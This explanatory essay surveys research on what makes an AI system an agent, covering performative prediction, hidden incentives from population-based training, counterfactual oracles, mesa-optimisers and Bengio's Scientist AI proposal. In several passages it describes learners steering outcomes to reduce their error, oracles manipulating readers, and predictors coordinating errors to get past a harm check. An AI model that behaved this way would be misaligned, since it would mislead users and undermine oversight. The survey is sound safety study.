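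In this version, the mouse becomes aware of a change by learning. Suppose that the cheese has moved to the left and the mouse tries each direction 20 times. On average, it finds the cheese on 6 of its attempts to go right and 14 of its attempts to go left. If it never tried going left, it would notice that its success rate had fallen from 70 to 30 per cent, but it could work out that left was better only if it already knew that the cheese was always in one of the two squares.

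Repetition also explains how the consequences of a choice can affect the policy that produces it, which might otherwise look like an effect preceding its cause. Kenton and colleagues show this with a program that repeatedly chooses among slot machines. The payout rule affects the reward in the first round, and that reward affects the policy in the second. If the diagram omits the first round, it has a direct arrow from the payout rule to the policy, which summarises learning that runs forwards in time.

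But a system can become aware of a change in other ways. Kenton and colleagues point out that it's easy to tell a person about a change. Someone who hears that the cheese is now on the left nine times out of ten can go left on the first attempt. A simple program can do the same if it takes the two probabilities as inputs, does the multiplication above and picks the better direction. Its thousandth choice is no better than its first, so it doesn't learn by the textbook definition, but it changes direction whenever new probabilities make that worthwhile. If the probabilities counted as experience, so would a thermostat's temperature readings, and almost any device that responds to its surroundings would be a learner.

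Adaptation in this sense is therefore broader than learning. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a 2023 follow-up by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, borrows Dennett's classification of agents, which adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning or by learning from others. For example, a person can respond to cold weather by putting on a coat, while a species may evolve thicker fur over many generations.

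MacDermott and colleagues also treat adaptation as a matter of degree. One can measure how quickly a system adapts, how many kinds of change it can handle, and how well it does after a change compared with before. By the last measure, the adapting mouse loses nothing when the cheese moves, while the frozen mouse loses 40 percentage points.

### Thermostats and trained policies

Suppose someone replaces a heater with a device that cools the room when switched on. The thermostat still turns the device on when the room is cold, so the room gets colder and the device stays on. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the new device, they would probably have built the thermostat to switch on when the room was warm. The thermostat together with its design process is therefore an agent.

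"Discovering Agents" applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. If the effects of the actions had been different during training, training would have produced a different policy, so the system that includes the training process is an agent. The finished policy is generally not an agent, because nothing in it changes when its actions start to have different effects.

The word "generally" allows for exceptions, such as the network that Lampinen and colleagues trained to imitate an experimenter. This network can adapt after training if its actions have different effects, because it learned how to find out what its actions do.

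Butlin counts ordinary frozen policies as agents because of how they came about, so the two accounts disagree about the robots at the fork. The robot that learned to go right before engineers froze its policy is an agent on Butlin's account. It is not an agent on Kenton and colleagues' account, because it would still walk to the door if someone removed the 10 points. The planner is an agent on Kenton and colleagues' account, because it goes left once its map is correct, but not on Butlin's, because it has never learned anything.

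When the effects of its actions change, the planner can compute a new policy from the new effects without anyone else's help. Even if an engineer can rewrite the frozen policy as easily as the planner's map, she first has to work out that going left is now better. With the planner, she only has to enter the fact that the door leads to nothing.

The accounts also disagree about programs that choose between slot machines. Kenton and colleagues' algorithms label the choice of machine a decision and the payout a utility, but Butlin generally denies that such a program is an agent. The mouse's repeated task has the same structure, since its choice in one episode doesn't change the situation it faces in the next. A program that had learned only how to find this cheese would therefore pass Kenton and colleagues' test for agency but normally fail Butlin's.

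### Feedback

A thermostat comes closer to counting as an agent on Flint's account. In *Feedback is central to agency*, Flint suggests that an agent is a kind of device that creates a feedback loop between itself and the world. The device's behaviour depends on the consequences of its earlier behaviour, and it moves the whole system towards a target in a wide variety of environments.

Flint illustrates this with cars. If a car only has to follow one known route on an empty road, its designers can program every turn in advance, and it needs no feedback. If there are other vehicles on the road, it has to respond to its sensors, for example by moving left when one comes too close on the right. Flint calls this an adaptive system and gives the thermostat as another example. A more powerful car simulates many possible plans, picks one, drives for a few seconds and plans again. He calls this a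 two-level adaptive system, because the search for a plan is itself a process that moves towards a target.

He warns against treating planning as the only sophisticated kind of adaptation. A tree grows less on its shaded side, replaces lost limbs and changes its root structure when its water source shifts, all without searching through plans, as far as anyone knows.

"Adaptive" means something different here than in Kenton and colleagues' definition. If someone opens a window in winter, a thermostat keeps the heating on for longer. It responds to the change in temperature with the same rule as before. With the cooling device, it would need a different rule, and it can't change its rule. Flint's requirement that a device work in many environments brings the two definitions closer, because the thermostat works with an open window but not with the cooling device. The dispute is then partly about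 which environments matter.

A system can also pass Kenton and colleagues' test without a feedback loop. The program that calculates which way the mouse should go could make a single choice and then shut down, without receiving any information about the result. It would still have chosen differently if the probabilities it received had been different. Feedback is one way for a system to find out what its actions do, and often the best way when nobody can supply that information in advance.

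The tree is harder to classify. When one side is shaded, growing there brings in less light, and the tree grows less on that side, so its behaviour changes when the effects of that behaviour change. But it may be responding to the shade itself rather than to the reduced benefit of growing there. An experimenter could test this by feeding the shaded branches so that growth there benefited the tree as much as before. If the tree still grew less on that side, its response would resemble the thermostat's, except that evolution rather than designers would have produced it.

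### What counts as a policy?

In the comments on *Discovering Agents*, zac_kenton's (2022) Alignment Forum summary of the paper, Ryan Carey agreed that the definition works when somebody has already divided the variables into events and mechanisms. But a physical system doesn't come with this division. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than how to do it.

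The program that takes two probabilities as inputs counts as an agent under one description of those inputs but not under the other. If the probabilities describe mechanisms, the program's policy changes from "go right" to "go left" when they change, so it is an agent. If they are ordinary observations, it is not an agent, because it always follows the same policy, which is to go right when both numbers are above a half or both are below it, and to go left when one is above and the other below.

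Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, accepted that the method relies on the division, but replied that a repeated game supplies one naturally, citing the slot machine example. Mechanisms govern all the rounds, while events happen anew in each one. This helps in the program's case, where the probabilities belong with the mechanisms if they stay the same for hundreds of episodes, and are observations if they change every time. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a repetition of the same situation.

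The same summary, *Discovering Agents*, also appeared on the LessWrong forum, where a longer critique challenges the assumption that policies change slowly. Someone who burns a hand on a hot pan may use a cloth every time afterwards, so a single event can change a policy. People can also reflect on their policies and deliberately change them, and others who know this may take it into account. The arrows would then have to run from events to mechanisms as well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest studying changes on different timescales, which partly answers this objection because an experimenter can specify whether the system must adapt within a second, a lifetime or many generations. The difficulty remains when the policy changes during the episode under study.

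### A thermostat plus its designers

The same critic calls a system combined with its creation process a strange candidate for an agent. Most people think of agents as physical things, but this one consists of a device on a wall and engineers who may have finished their work years ago. The critic also notes that a "learnt policy" can mean an abstract description of behaviour or a copy of that description on a storage device, and that people don't normally call either an agent. One suggested remedy is to call the systems the paper describes "consequentialist".

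Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, though they anticipated that including this process might seem inconvenient. In the forum discussion, Everitt said that a thermostat "inherits its agency" from its designers. A spinal reflex likewise reflects what he called an agentic decision by evolution, because it would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world.

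This reply explains why thermostats seem purposeful, but it also counts many other things as agents. Hearts would have evolved differently if pumping blood had different effects, so if the reflex is an agent, a heart with its evolutionary history is one too. Even the rock in the pipe qualifies if a plumber chose it for its size, since the plumber would have chosen a bigger rock for a wider pipe. In these cases, the readiness to adapt belongs to the designers, the plumber or the evolving population. Saying that the device inherits this readiness can falsely suggest that the device would adapt on its own.

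Everitt mentioned a narrower notion that avoids this, a "proper agent", which would be agentic in itself and not merely because of its evolution, design or training. He thought a human would qualify, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but that an ant probably wouldn't quite. He described these thoughts as half-developed.

He also played down the practical difficulty of running the experiments. He thinks the work is mainly valuable for clarifying concepts, and that knowing what experiment would settle a question helps even if nobody can run it.

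### Functional agency

In a later definition, some of the requirements concern the system's internal workings. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) starts from the causal definition and lists three conditions for what it calls functional agency. The system must use information from its environment to generate actions towards an objective. It must be able to represent how actions relate to outcomes, which the paper calls having an outcome model. When this model changes, the system must be able to adapt its behaviour so that it meets its objective at least as well as before.

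The objective can come from somebody else, so functional agency concerns how a system pursues a goal and not whether the goal is its own. A system can meet the conditions to different degrees, as Miehling and colleagues illustrate with five examples:

| System | Outcome model | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None | None |
| Language model | Correlations between prompts and responses | Uses the conversation so far |
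| Autonomous car | Effects of steering and braking | Adjusts its driving to conditions |
| Robotic gripper | Effects of its grip and movements | Updates its policy after successes and failures |
| Human | Also includes what would have happened otherwise | Can revise how they learn |

The thermostat is not an agent by this definition, nor by the causal definition when one leaves out its designers. Miehling and colleagues write that its model is implicit in its design, which isn't enough, and they don't add the design process to make it qualify.

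Learning is one form of adaptation in this scheme, but functional agency does not require it. The gripper changes its policy through feedback, whereas a language model can adjust to a conversation without changing its parameters. A system with fixed parameters can therefore have functional agency if it uses new information about what its actions do.

The entry for language models is the most questionable. Miehling and colleagues place correlations at the lowest level of outcome model, but a correlation between an action and an outcome can be a poor guide to action, as the example of the prize and the frog showed. If a language model had only correlations, it would be doubtful whether it met the second condition. But the language model that Lampinen and colleagues tested could learn from its own experiments when given suitable examples. Determining whether a particular model has functional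 agency requires tests of this kind, in which the effects of its actions change and it has a chance to discover the change.

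## How a learner can come to steer what it learns about

The halving learner can't steer anything, because its answers have no effect on the numbers it labels. Few predictors in everyday use are this isolated, because people act on forecasts and their actions affect the data for the next forecast. A learner whose forecasts have this effect may come to influence events in ways that reduce its errors. Training may also produce a program that makes its own plans, even if people asked only for predictions.

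### Two forecasts that both come true

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In one of the paper's examples, a bank predicts that a customer may default on a loan and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose an agency publishes the same probability of failure within a year for many similar small banks. If the figure is below 0.3, depositors stay calm and 10 per cent of the banks fail. If it is 0.3 or higher, many depositors withdraw their money and 50 per cent fail. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 would therefore each match the failure rate that follows.

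To score the forecasts, count a failure as 1 and a survival as 0. If the published forecast is p and the true probability is q, then

expected squared error = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² measures how wrong the forecast is. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is, and it remains even when the forecast is exactly right.

| Published forecast | True probability | Expected squared error |
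|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A learner that only corrects past errors might publish each year's share of failed banks as its next forecast. If it starts at 0.2, it moves to 0.1 and stays there. If it starts at 0.4, it moves to 0.5 and stays there, although its errors are almost three times as large as they would be at 0.1. It stays at 0.5 because its records come only from years in which the forecast frightened depositors, and 0.5 is the best forecast on those records.

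Selection over time works differently. Suppose many agencies forecast for separate groups of banks, and every few years the agencies with the largest errors close and copies of the most accurate ones replace them. The agencies that publish 0.1 will take over, even if none of them has any information about depositors.

In this example, the more predictable outcome is also the better one only by coincidence. Suppose a forecast of 0.8 or more causes a panic in which 98 per cent of the banks fail. A forecast of 0.98 then also comes true, and its expected squared error is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. Selection for accuracy now favours agencies that cause a disaster by forecasting it.

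### Fitting the data and choosing the data

Perdomo and colleagues define two standards that separate these learners. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when people act on the predictions of model θ. A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data it causes:

θ_stable = argmin over θ′ of the expected loss of θ′ on D(θ_stable)

It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model faces the data that it causes itself:

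θ_optimal = argmin over θ of the expected loss of θ on D(θ)

The first definition compares models on fixed data, whereas the second lets the data change with the model. In the original bank example, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 are both stable, but only 0.1 is optimal.

An optimal forecast need not even be accurate. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2p, where p is the published probability of heads, a learner that starts at 0.5 and keeps correcting itself moves to 0.7, then 0.74, then 0.748, and approaches 0.75, the only forecast that matches the coin's true probability. Its expected squared error there is 0.1875. A forecast of 0.833 has a slightly lower expected error, 0.183, even though the true probability is then only 0.767. The exaggeration makes the coin more predictable, which reduces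 the expected error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

Repeated correction doesn't always lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does so quickly if the loss function is suitably smooth and curved and if small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. The bank example breaks the last condition, since the failure rate jumps when the forecast reaches 0.3. Regulators might instead rescue the banks when the forecast was high, so that only 10 per cent failed, and relax when it was low, so that half failed. The learner's forecast would then alternate between 0.1 and 0.5 for ever.

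When correction settles, the result may still be poor. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where correction converges to the model with the highest expected loss on its own data. Checking forecasts against outcomes may not reveal the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data but whose predictions are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. An auditor who compared the agency's 0.5 with the failure rate would find that they matched exactly.

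### Which training set-ups exploit their influence

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests which learners take advantage of effects like these. It defines an incentive as present if some behaviour would improve performance, and as hidden from a learner that wouldn't learn that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and experience. For example, the learner that rests at 0.5 has an incentive to publish 0.1, but the incentive is hidden because the learner's way of learning doesn't respond to it.

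In the simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now but removes the other number's variance from the error later, and a learner that makes this trade fails the test.

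Another test adapts the prisoner's dilemma so that a learner plays each round against its own previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected | −1 | −1/2 |

Cooperating always lowers the learner's current reward by half a point and raises its reward in the next round by one point. The designers set the learner to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should always defect.

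Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method engineers use to tune learning algorithms. It runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations trained this way often failed the tests, although the measure of performance was the same. Each learner still adjusted itself only to its current errors or rewards. But a learner that happened to sacrifice some performance early did better later, so more copies of it survived.

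Failures also occurred when selection took place after every step, so looking further ahead can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suspected that selection was also picking up a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round and is being rewarded for that. To check, they ran a learner without a population or selection. It kept one estimate of the immediate reward for cooperating and another for defecting, and usually took the action with the higher estimate. Because it tended to repeat itself, the estimate for cooperating came mainly from rounds that followed cooperation, and the estimate for defecting from rounds that followed defection. This could cancel the half point that defecting gains in each round. In three of five runs, the learner went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, so it exploited its influence without anything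 resembling foresight.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service whose learner predicts what readers will click on. Showing an article increases readers' interest in its topic, and readers who dislike what they see return less often. Population-based training produced more accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and drove some types of reader away faster. The extra influence appeared only in learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate. The simulation was built so that articles change readers, so it provides no evidence about how strongly real news services do so, but it does show that a change in the training method can increase the effect.

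Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefits from any sacrifice it makes. This worked well in the simple tests, though some cooperation remained in small populations, but it did not work well in the simulated news service.

These results make it harder to say which system is the agent. The selection procedure and its population together behave like a system that chooses outputs for their later effects, and would favour different learners if those effects changed. But a single learner copied from the winning population may simply publish 0.1 every year, just as the frozen robot goes right at the fork.

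### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

One way to remove the incentive is to score a forecast only when it cannot have influenced anyone. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes this for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. The paper assumes the worst case, in which the oracle is an extremely capable agent that would manipulate its readers if this increased its reward.

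Their counterfactual oracle writes down its answer, and a random event with a small probability then decides whether anyone will see it. If the event occurs, the answer stays hidden, an automatic system waits for the true outcome, and the oracle receives a score. If the event does not occur, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. With F for the quantity in question, o for the answer and S for the scoring rule, the reward is

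R = S(F, o) if nobody reads the answer, and 0 otherwise

Under a rule such as S = −(F − o)², the oracle's best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) attributes this to a missing causal path. The oracle's answer can still change the world in which people read it, but nothing in that world affects the oracle's reward.

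Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If a prediction was hidden, the company earned a fixed amount. If it was published, the company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. A company that would have earned 6 earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. A learner that corrected itself on published predictions would have raised its prediction from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88, and eventually to 10.5, where prediction and profit agree.

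So the oracle's published answers are often wrong about what will happen, which can be what readers need from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, because the answer leads them to prevent the harm. In that paper's variant of the design, answers are hidden only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.

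The original design limits which questions people can ask, because an automatic system must be able to check the answer when nobody has acted on it. For example, asking whether a medical treatment works gets a useful answer only if doctors also test the treatment when the oracle's answer is hidden. If they respond to a hidden answer by asking another oracle the same question, the first oracle may predict the effects of the second oracle's answer.

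In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the oracle is still an agent that maximises reward rather than a mere predictor, but manipulating readers no longer increases that reward. This protection depends on the oracle pursuing the reward its designers specified, and training may not produce an oracle that does.

### When training produces a planner

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system was optimised to do from what it optimises for. They call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, whereas the person who designed it was one because they searched through possible designs.

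A learning algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through settings of a model. The model it finds is usually more like the bottle cap, which does no searching. But the model could also be an optimiser, in which case Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser. The planner at the fork would be one if training, instead of a programmer, had produced its search procedure and goal.

The two optimisers can have different objectives. Suppose a training process rewards a system for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. A system that searches for routes to doors and one that searches for routes to red things get the same reward. If the doors are later blue and the maze contains other red objects, the second system will still navigate competently, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

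Why would training produce a planner at all? Hubinger and colleagues argue that searching at the time of use pays off when situations vary a great deal. They offer a simple model in which a training process has a total effort P to spend, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. The environment has N kinds of situation, each requiring a different policy. Giving the system the ability to do x bits of search for itself costs f(x), and the process divides the rest of its effort among the N situations. The effort available in each situation is then

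(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose, for illustration, that P = 1,000 and f(x) = x². If there is only one kind of situation, the best choice is half a bit of search, which is negligible compared with the thousand bits of tuning. With 100 kinds, tuning alone provides 10 bits for each, while devoting all of P to search provides about 32. Search helps because the system can apply all of it to whichever situation it is in.

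A training process that favours short programs might produce one that finds a path through any maze, even if training uses only one long maze, because such a program can be short while a list of turns through that maze takes many bits. Training on tasks that involve people may also lead a system to plan, because people plan, and a system that can work out what a planner will do may be able to use the same machinery for its own choices.

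Other considerations make it less likely that a model will learn to search. Noughts and crosses needs only a few fixed rules, so a model can play it without search. A penalty on computing time favours ready-made responses over search. Most training methods improve a model in small steps, and a partial search procedure may work no better than none, so training may never produce a complete one. Hubinger and colleagues present these considerations as theoretical and describe their model as a toy. They judged that the systems of 2019 did not contain dangerous optimisers, and they leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

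Lampinen and colleagues trained a network by imitation, and it could then experiment to pursue a new target. The target was part of its input, however, so the study shows that passive training can produce a way of pursuing a goal, but not whether it can produce a goal that the system carries from one task to the next.

### From agent-like behaviour to agent-like structure

It seems impossible to tell from a system's behaviour whether it contains a planner. If a large enough table listed the planner's move for every possible history, a program that only looked up entries would behave the same way without a goal, a model of the world or any search.

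But something had to produce the table, and the easiest way to fill it in is to run the planner. This suggests a weaker claim, that agent-like behaviour always points to agent-like structure either in the program or in the process that produced it. The robot that got its policy at the fork from a random draw is an exception, but only because the draw had a one in four chance of success. With 100 two-way choices and a single successful combination, the chance would be one in 2^100. If someone still produced a successful policy, we could reasonably suspect that they had searched through a great many random policies and kept the one that worked, which is itself a kind of optimisation.

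Proving the claim would require precise definitions, and these could make it true by definition if they counted as agent-like only behaviour that an agent-like structure can produce. Bacteria are a difficult case because they move towards food more often than chance would predict, but their chemistry already encodes which movements help. It's unclear whether this counts as a model or as the result of an earlier search by evolution.

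Even if the weaker claim is true, it helps little with a trained system. Effective behaviour would show that optimisation took place either during training or in the finished system, but it would not show which, and Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with that distinction.

### Language models as predictors and as agents

Suppose a language model receives the record of a chess game in which a beginner has been losing pieces carelessly. If the model was trained only to predict text, it should continue with another careless move, even if it could find a better one, as it might in the record of a game between grandmasters. A model that developers have rewarded for winning should choose the better move in both games, so it acts more like an agent than a model that only predicts what agents do.

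Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, draw the line in a similar place. They say agency rests on three "pillars", each a matter of degree: affordances (the range of things the system can do), goal-directedness and intelligence. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. In their view, a language model that only models human text lacks goal-directedness, but usually acquires it when developers train it further to follow instructions and reward it for responses that people approve of.

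Their definition is broad enough to count a classifier as having a preference if its training gives one class twice as much weight as another. A spam filter with an extra penalty for losing real mail therefore has a preference, although it doesn't select labels for their later effects. Rewarding a system for a whole conversation is a clearer case, because training can then credit an early sentence for what the user says later. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, a non-profit where Bengio works, similarly argues that training an assistant to please people makes the consequences of its outputs matter to it, which leads to flattery and unintended goals.

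Pure prediction doesn't remove the problem entirely. To predict what a determined person will write in a new situation, a model may need to work out what would serve that person's goals. Otherwise it will predict people poorly outside familiar cases. But a model that can work this out may produce text that serves those goals as effectively as the person's own writing would have. The goal still comes from the context, and a different opening would lead to text that serves a different goal, but this may not reassure readers who receive only the text.

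It also takes little work to make such a predictor part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe a program that repeatedly asks a model what an agent with a certain goal would do, takes that action, and adds the result to the next question. Such a program could ask the chess model for a grandmaster's move at every turn. The combined system would then choose moves that lead to a win, even though the predictor itself had not changed.

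Selection can also give a learner influence over what it learns about, as in Krueger and colleagues' tests. If a company releases several versions of a model trained only to predict and keeps the one whose users return most often, it is selecting for effects on users, even if no single version learns from those effects.

### Whether tools tend to become agents

In 2011 and afterwards, Holden Karnofsky argued that advanced AI could take the form of tools. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide. An agent would calculate the best action and carry it out. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the execution, so he saw no reason to expect a tool to trick anyone.

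The essayist Gwern disagrees in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The "want" is figurative, since his argument is about what people will build and what works best. People use a map to get somewhere, so they will prefer a car that drives them there. Waiting for human approval also slows a system down. If a person takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. In chess played with computer help, humans at first chose most of the moves, but by around 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided who lost.

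This economic argument is strong, but it applies to a person and a machine working together. Together they have to pursue the person's goals, but the machine may need to do only part of that work. Someone could set a new task every morning and let the machine plan no further than the evening. As machines improve, though, the person contributes less and has more reason to delegate the longer plans. To counter this, Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 dividing the work among many specialised AI services, with no single general agent. Hubinger and colleagues mention that such a division might make learned optimisers less likely, since narrow tasks reward general search less.

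Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that chooses which data to learn from, which parts of an input to examine and how long to compute can do better than one that doesn't. The threshold learner supports his point about choosing data, since it needs ten labels instead of a thousand. But most of these choices happen inside a computation or a training run. A network that concentrates on one corner of a picture isn't acting on the world by doing so, and a learner that selects examples from a fixed archive need not have goals about anything outside it.

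He adds that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose to do nothing but communicate. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. The assumption matters because Hutter's guarantees for pure prediction tasks are much weaker for AIXI than for a plain predictor.

Gwern's best reply to Karnofsky may be about Google Maps itself. The program only suggests routes, but thousands of drivers follow them, which changes the traffic it predicts. Whether it steers traffic to improve its own scores depends on how engineers train and select it, and removing its ability to act directly doesn't settle that.

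### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In 2020, Bengio thought that machines would have to learn by interacting with the world. He now leads the most developed proposal for keeping a capable learner from becoming an agent. The proposed system, Scientist AI, which he and his colleagues described in 2025, would generate causal theories to explain its data and use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. People could use it for research, or to block another AI system's action if the estimated probability of harm was too high.

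Several design features address the routes to agency described above. The training data are fixed, so changing the world can't improve the training score. The system keeps no memory between questions. It treats most text as evidence that somebody wrote it, and separately estimates whether the text is true. This makes it more likely to explain human goals without adopting them.

Bengio and colleagues recognise that several different forecasts could each come true if published, which would in effect let even a sincere predictor choose between them, as between 0.1 and 0.5 in the bank example. They propose asking what would happen if the forecast had no influence, as with the counterfactual oracle. The bank question then has one correct answer. But if the system's own data rule out the imagined situation, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer fits, so the system must reject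 such questions.

They also argue that theories with hidden agendas are unlikely, because under a prior that favours short theories, 10 extra bits of instructions make a theory 1,024 times less probable. Hubinger and colleagues' argument about length gives a reason to doubt this. If a search procedure is the shortest way to predict people who plan, a good theory would already include one, with no penalty for extra length. Extra bits would be needed only to direct the search at a goal of the system's own, and it is unclear how many.

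Research poses a further difficulty, because some causal facts can be learned only by intervening. In the proposal, the system suggests experiments and people carry them out. But if the system chooses its suggestions for the information they will yield, it affects what it later learns, so it is no longer a passive learner over the whole cycle of research. Bengio and colleagues warn that such a system might tamper with its sources of information, and they propose to exclude tampering from the experiments it considers.

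In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical argument for the proposal. They require training to be "consequence-invariant", which means that it never selects a predictor based on what happens after people use its predictions. This rules out rewards for later outcomes, as well as the outer loop of selection that caused failures in Krueger and colleagues' tests. Under this and other assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm when it operates behind a safety check. To get past the check, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are rare among all possible ones and that nothing in training would favor them.

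The argument depends heavily on the rarity assumption. If harm required 40 independent errors, each with a probability of one half, the chance of them all occurring would be about one in a trillion. Errors with a common cause can be far more likely to occur together, and a learned planner with its own goal would be a common cause. Bengio and colleagues can reply that their training never rewards such a planner for its effects. Hubinger and colleagues' argument suggests that one might still arise because planning helps with prediction, although there would then be no particular reason for its goal to be harmful.

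The proof also leaves practical gaps. Bengio and colleagues specify what the processing of the training data must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it. Their guarantee does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. It also does not prevent anyone from building the predictor into an agent, which is part of their plan. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a separate program that receives a goal and proposes an action, such as installing a software update. The predictor estimates the consequences, and fixed safety criteria determine whether the action goes ahead, needs human approval or is replaced by a safer alternative.

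Consequence-invariance may be hardest to maintain after release. If a company replaces a predictor because customers disliked its forecasts, or keeps one because its forecasts proved accurate once published, the company is selecting predictors by the consequences of their forecasts, even if the training code never does. In the bank example, a few rounds of such choices would be enough to favour whichever forecast makes the banks most predictable.

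## How the verdict depends on the way a system is described

When a company selects predictors by their effects, someone looking for an agent may find one in the company but none in the predictors. David Abel and several colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that whether a system learns or is an agent always depends on how we choose to describe it.

### Every agent as a search

Their argument about learning uses the thin mathematical definition, on which any function from histories to actions is an agent. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues call any non-empty set of such agents a basis. A learning rule, σ, picks one member of the basis after each history. The basis generates an agent λ if some learning rule reproduces everything λ does:

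λ(h) = σ(h)(h) for every history h that can occur

Here σ(h) is the base agent that the rule picks after history h, and σ(h)(h) is what that base agent does next. For example, each setting of a neural network's weights can be a base agent. The training procedure is then a learning rule that moves from one setting to another.

By Theorem 3.1, every agent in every environment has infinitely many bases that generate it without containing it. Every agent therefore behaves as if it were searching through a set of other agents. Abel and colleagues treat this implicit search as the behavioural signature of learning.

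The proof constructs the bases by numbering the histories that can occur. One base agent copies λ on the odd-numbered histories and does something different on the even-numbered ones, while another does the reverse. Neither is λ, but a rule that always picks the one currently copying λ reproduces λ exactly. Three base agents also work if each copies λ on every third history, starting from a different one, and the same goes for four, five and so on.

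### Left three times, then right

Suppose a system goes left on its first three steps and right on every later step, whatever it observes. Let the basis contain two agents, "always left" and "always right". The learning rule picks "always left" three times and "always right" from then on. On this description, the system tries one policy, switches to another and stops learning.

If the basis contains the system itself, the rule can pick that one member at every step, so there is no switching and the system learns nothing.

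The method used in the proof gives another basis, with the base agents P and Q:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | left | left | left | right | right | right | right | right |
| P | left | right | left | left | right | left | right | left |
| Q | right | left | right | right | left | right | left | right |

P matches the system on odd steps and Q on even steps. The rule has to alternate between P and Q forever, so under this description the system never stops learning.

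The system behaves the same way in all three cases. But P and Q can't help anyone predict its behaviour, because constructing them requires already knowing what the system does at every step. "Always left" and "always right" are simple policies that somebody might have listed before watching the system.

### Search that never stops

An agent is a continual learner, relative to a basis that generates it, if no possible history, however unlikely, leads it to behave like a single base agent from then on. A reinforcement learning problem is continual if all the best agents for it are continual learners.

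Abel and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that has ten sets of rules, which determine the outcomes and rewards of actions. At each step, the environment switches to another set with probability 0.001, and the agent can't tell from its observations which set applies. Each base agent has a fixed table of estimated values. It acts at random 15 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. No base agent is best for long, because its table becomes wrong when the rules next change.

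Abel and colleagues compared two programs that used a form of temporal-difference learning. One always corrected a tenth of each error, and the other corrected a share that shrank to zero over time. The first program received more reward on average over 250 runs. They call this result unsurprising, and it mainly illustrates what the definition is meant to capture.

Even here, whether the problem is continual depends on the basis. If someone adds the best agents, which keep adapting forever, to the basis, each of them matches a base agent from its first step. None of them is then a continual learner, so the problem is no longer continual, even though the environment and the agents haven't changed.

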